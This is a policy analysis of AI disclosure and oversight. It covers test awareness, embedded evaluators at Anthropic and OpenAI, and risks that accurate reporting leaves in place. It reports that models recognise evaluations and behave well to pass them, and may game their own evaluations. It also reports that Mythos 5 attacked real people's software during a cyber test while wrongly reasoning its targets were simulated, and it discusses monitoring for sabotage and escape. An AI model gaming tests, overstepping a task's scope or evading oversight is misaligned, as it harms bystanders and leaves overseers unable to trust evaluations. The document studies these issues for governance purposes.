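A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens a good result as evidence of safety, but does not prove bad behaviour. Suppose a regulator thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a safe model passes a test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the regulator's estimate to under 3%. But if a dangerous model usually recognises the test and behaves well, and so passes 80% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 17%. The test is then almost useless, but the regulator has no more reason than before to think the model is dangerous. Safe models recognise tests too, because many test scenarios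 are visibly artificial.

Bad results are more trustworthy than good ones. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, and they recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to believe that nothing is real.

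Models' awareness of being tested also makes progress harder to measure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The improved scores alone cannot settle this.

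Experts disagree about whether *honeypots*, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. UK AISI found this disagreement among the 25 people from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits interviewed for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026. The institute concluded that existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems but depend on features of those systems that may not last. Developers do not routinely track many of these features, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

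### When disclosure stops working

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure can remedy one kind of ignorance about AI but not others. Rost compares six governance arrangements, ordered by how far the AI's abilities exceed its overseers', and rates each on six requirements from political theory, such as accountability.

COMPAS, software that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is at the low end. It predicts little better than untrained volunteers do. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if they had access, so making the company disclose it would largely restore oversight. Frontier models are at the high end because they may game their own evaluations or take part in the process that is supposed to govern them. In Rost's view, even full access to a model's weights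 and training records does not solve this problem.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. Rost devised the framework and was the only person to rate the cases. One of the six cases is an analogy with nuclear inspections rather than an existing system for governing AI. Some of the most capable models are also governed only by companies' voluntary commitments, so weak institutions might explain the failures just as well as the models' capability. Rost acknowledges these limits and offers the pattern as a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

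The distinction is still useful, but a single model can present both kinds of problem. Much of what outsiders do not know about frontier models consists of ordinary trade secrets, which disclosure could reveal. Access also helps, up to a point, with models that recognise tests. Anthropic could estimate how often awareness of being tested shaped Mythos 5.2's choices only because its investigators could examine the model's internal states.

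### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The best reply to Rost is that outsiders should check the evidence themselves rather than rely on what a company publishes. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions.

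Anthropic has given six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto their conclusions. This is much closer access than METR had for a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, when the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers and interviews.

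Two assessments that METR published on 5 November show what outsiders can learn from deeper access. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had estimated that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was arguably accurate, but it misled readers about how close the company was to a twofold speedup.

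In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which readers of the public report could not have checked.

Outsiders still have to take much of the evidence on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. This is a reasonable concern if, as in Ding's model, news of one developer's progress makes rivals speed up. METR was free to share its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing,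 which they seldom do with a system card. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Its public disagreement with Anthropic in November is some evidence of independence. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement, whereas a developer could not opt out of Illinois's compulsory audits.

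### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI announced more limited access on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
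| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

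OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication and to redact confidential information. It may not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supplies much of the information that Staufer and colleagues found missing elsewhere. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce's final report will list the access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This will let readers judge how thoroughly Transluce could investigate, which they could not do from a test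 score alone.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Transluce will send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them, but the public will not.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees often know about problems that an outsider would not think to look for. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors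 over time.

A dispute over access began within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the scope of Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

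The public knows about the disagreement partly because Apollo Research had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, as its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. Without that right, Apollo might have had to publish a reassuring result about one part of one model's training, which readers could easily have mistaken for a finding about OpenAI's models in general.

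## Risks that accurate disclosure would leave in place

Some dangers would remain even if every developer filed every report the law requires and every report was complete and true. The evidence about these dangers comes mostly from scenarios and close readings of the rules, which can show where a gap might be but not how much harm it will allow.

### Risks without a culprit

People usually sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) add structural risk, which comes from the situation competing companies or states are in. They distinguish the categories by asking what would change if one person behaved differently. A terrorist who abandoned an attack would prevent a misuse, and a more careful engineer might prevent an accident. But a structural risk would stay about the same, because everyone else would still face the same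 pressures.

AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by letting one country track another's missile submarines, which are safe only while nobody can find them. The software would work as intended, so an accurate report on it would list no malfunction. The other country would still fear losing its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis it might escalate first. Publishing the report could increase that fear.

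Disclosure can reveal some structural causes of harm if the rules require companies to report them. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. The car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Regulators would have learned that the brake was off if they had asked about disabled safety features, but not from a report on the car's vision system.

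Answering that question would not have removed the pressure, though. The last of the four steps from a published fact to a safer model fails here, because being careful still puts a developer at a disadvantage, as it does in the race models.

### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a catastrophe with no single cause. Harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust. Eventually a modest shock, which a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse.

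Developers can each report their own effects accurately without revealing the risk those effects create together. Suppose twenty developers each sell a model that automates 4% of a country's paid work. Each developer would truthfully report a modest effect, but together the models would have automated 80% of the work. No single developer knows the total, so requiring each one to disclose what it knows cannot reveal it.

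California's law also leaves out harm that adds up over many incidents, because it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause enough harm. A thousand cyberattacks that each destroyed $2 million of property would cost $2 billion, twice the law's threshold, but none would count. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report preceded the law, did not cover AI's effects on work or the environmental effects of data centres.

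*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever sought power. According to the paper, economies and governments serve human interests largely because they need people to take part, and that need weakens once machines do most jobs better. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits, for example, would have less reason to look after its citizens.

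This process would also weaken disclosure. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting and consumer choice to become less effective, and readers of a safety report can use both to make a developer change course. Employees would have less influence too. Fear of losing researchers may have contributed to OpenAI's pause on Astra, but that fear would matter much less if AI did most of the research.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both scenarios. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, one disruption makes the next worse, but Jedlička points out that disruptions can also provoke a response that slows the process. A wave of AI fraud might lead to new laws or a boycott long before any collapse. Kasirzadeh also does not specify how much accumulated harm would be too much, which makes the scenario hard to test.

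Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues extend current trends and imagine a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Past technologies caused political conflict, and AI probably will too. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate the objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Neither side has measured whether political opposition or corporate influence is stronger. If Jedlička is right, information matters more, because people have to notice a loss of influence before they can resist it.

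Developers have some of the necessary evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real chatbot use for situations in which relying on AI distorts a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and a developer could report how often these occur. But the study describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and more deeply rooted in society than these situations, so a count of conversations would miss most of it.

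Somebody would have to measure human disempowerment across society as a whole. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kulveit and colleagues propose estimating human disempowerment, preventing excessive AI influence and strengthening human influence. The measurements are still at an early stage. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists open research problems, including how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points are. It warns that people might not notice the change until they have given up their authority.

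Bengio and colleagues also treat systemic risks as a separate category, which covers effects on jobs and human autonomy. Kasirzadeh and two people who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* belonged to the writing group, so this is not independent support for the two scenarios.

### Developers outside the rules

A reporting law produces no information about developers it does not cover. Most frontier-model rules select developers partly by how much computing power they use for training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger. In September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Newer models also improve when they get more computing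 time to answer a question, which a training threshold does not count.

Which operations to count is also open to argument. Suppose a developer uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to generate artificial training data. The model exceeds California's threshold only if both amounts count. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are often imperfect but consider them necessary, and they want governments to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

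Under California's revenue test, a start-up that had raised $5 billion but sold almost nothing could train a leading model without having to publish a safety framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies by a measure such as their spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as an example threshold. The rules could then cover a company's models and also how it protects its technical secrets and screens its staff. The company would report at regular intervals, so it could not avoid a report by saying that a release was not a frontier model, as OpenAI did of GPT-4.1.

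A spending test would still miss cheaper models, which could become dangerous as the field advances. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no "very good answer" to this.

Open-weight models make this problem urgent. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured their lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. By this measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

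Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Raschka notes that developers may also have stronger private models. General scores are only a rough guide to a particular danger, but all these estimates are under a year. A closed model's safeguards therefore keep a dangerous ability out of public reach for only a limited time.

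Some of these abilities are already practical. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test of GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM 5.3 identified the flaws behind security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but users had not yet received, and it wrote working attacks on six releases.

California and the EU can try to enforce their rules against a foreign company that does business there, but they have little practical power over people who download and modify its model. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot voluntarily explained how it had reduced that model's ability to write such attacks before releasing the weights. Anyone with the weights can try to train that ability back in, so Moonshot's account could be accurate and still not describe the model an attacker uses.

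### Harm before release

A developer may use a powerful model for months before it publishes anything about it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies which facts about internal use developers should disclose. They propose a list covering models' capabilities, how the company uses them, its safeguards and its internal rules. They would give priority to four disclosures:

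| Disclosure | Risk it would reveal | Risk it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond | Nobody is watching for sabotage or escape | Behaviour nobody thought to monitor |
| How internal models' abilities differ from those of public models | A sudden improvement in hacking, for example | The developer keeps using the model anyway |
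| What safeguards apply to internal models | Missing monitoring or human approval | A safeguard that fails in use |
| How many changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how | AI is building its successor largely unsupervised | Mistakes or sabotage that the expert misses |

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face began at a random point between two reports, the next report would come 45 days later on average, long after the attack had ended. An earlier report might have revealed that OpenAI switched off safety filters for such tests, but only if somebody had asked about the tests.

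Disclosure requirements might not have covered the model mainly responsible for the attack. Charnock and colleagues cover models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. This model was being tested rather than evaluating others, so a developer could argue that it was outside the definition unless it also did privileged work.

Charnock and colleagues expect detailed questions to improve safety partly by bringing in experts who can find weaknesses. They cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They also acknowledge that disclosure could backfire, because rivals might copy a company that revealed it was moving computing power into automated AI research. They would therefore send such figures to regulators or trusted outsiders.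 They concede that reports are hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead.

Even a truthful report needs a reader with the power to intervene, and SB 53 does not give California that power.

### Instruments for the remaining risks

Each of these risks interrupts the path from information to safety at a different point, so no single instrument deals with all of them.

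| Remaining risk | Step that fails | Instrument that could act on it | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition that penalises care | Reactions do not make the safer course cheaper | Joint limit | Rivals have to agree on it and punish cheating |
| Small harms that add up | No developer has the full facts to disclose | Public resilience, guided by official measurements | Nobody knows which level is dangerous |
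| Developers below the thresholds | The law requires no disclosure | Liability | Small companies cannot pay for large disasters |
| Foreign and modified open-weight models | Nobody can make every user act safely | Public resilience | Defences take time to build |
| Internal use | Nobody with power over the developer reacts in time | Safety standard | Regulators may lack the skill to set or enforce it |

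A safety standard for internal use could require secure test environments, constant monitoring or a waiting period. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing its Mythos Preview model for signs of misalignment before making it widely available inside the company. A regulator could require such a wait, but it would need to know whether 24 hours was long enough and whether the tests worked. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider regulators' lack of resources and competence the biggest practical obstacle to such rules.

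Liability needs no computing or revenue threshold, so it can apply to developers that reporting laws miss. But the smaller a company is, the less of a disaster's damage it can pay for. Liability is also a poor remedy for small harms that add up across many products. If a thousand AI products each slightly reduced public trust, no court could sensibly divide the blame among them.

Joint limits address competition most directly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list four requirements: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to set the limit, a technical way to monitor compliance, and the political means to punish violations. The dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity suggests that developers have not yet agreed on where to set the limit. Countries have cooperated on dangerous technologies before, for example through the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol,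 which protects the ozone layer.

A limit would also have to cover foreign developers. If American companies stopped improving their public models for three months while Chinese developers kept their current pace, the best open-weight model would roughly catch up. The American companies would then have a strong reason to abandon the limit.

Public resilience means preparing society to withstand attacks and disruptions that nobody prevented. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even if some models are unsafe or reach the wrong hands. Their essay announces a research organisation to study resilience and sets out priorities, but it does not test whether resilience works. It shows that Bommasani, a prominent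 supporter of transparency, thinks much more is needed.

The Firefox case shows how resilience could help. If users received security fixes as soon as these became public, attackers would have less time to exploit the flaws, whichever model they used. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a world full of dangerous, cheap models would justify massive spending on protecting critical infrastructure. They are much warier of strict controls on who may possess such models, which could threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

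Defences may not improve fast enough. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society no longer absorbs technological shocks reliably, partly because destructive uses are easier to find than constructive ones. Their explanation is general, and they do not measure it for AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier models to help defenders too, but society's defences would then depend on the companies whose risks it is trying to control.

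Accurate disclosure could give defenders more time. If the developer of a closed model promptly warned them about a new hacking ability, they might have about three months before a downloadable model had the same ability, and longer if the warning came before the closed model was released. That might be enough time to fix a browser, but probably not to replace the old software that runs a hospital or a water system.
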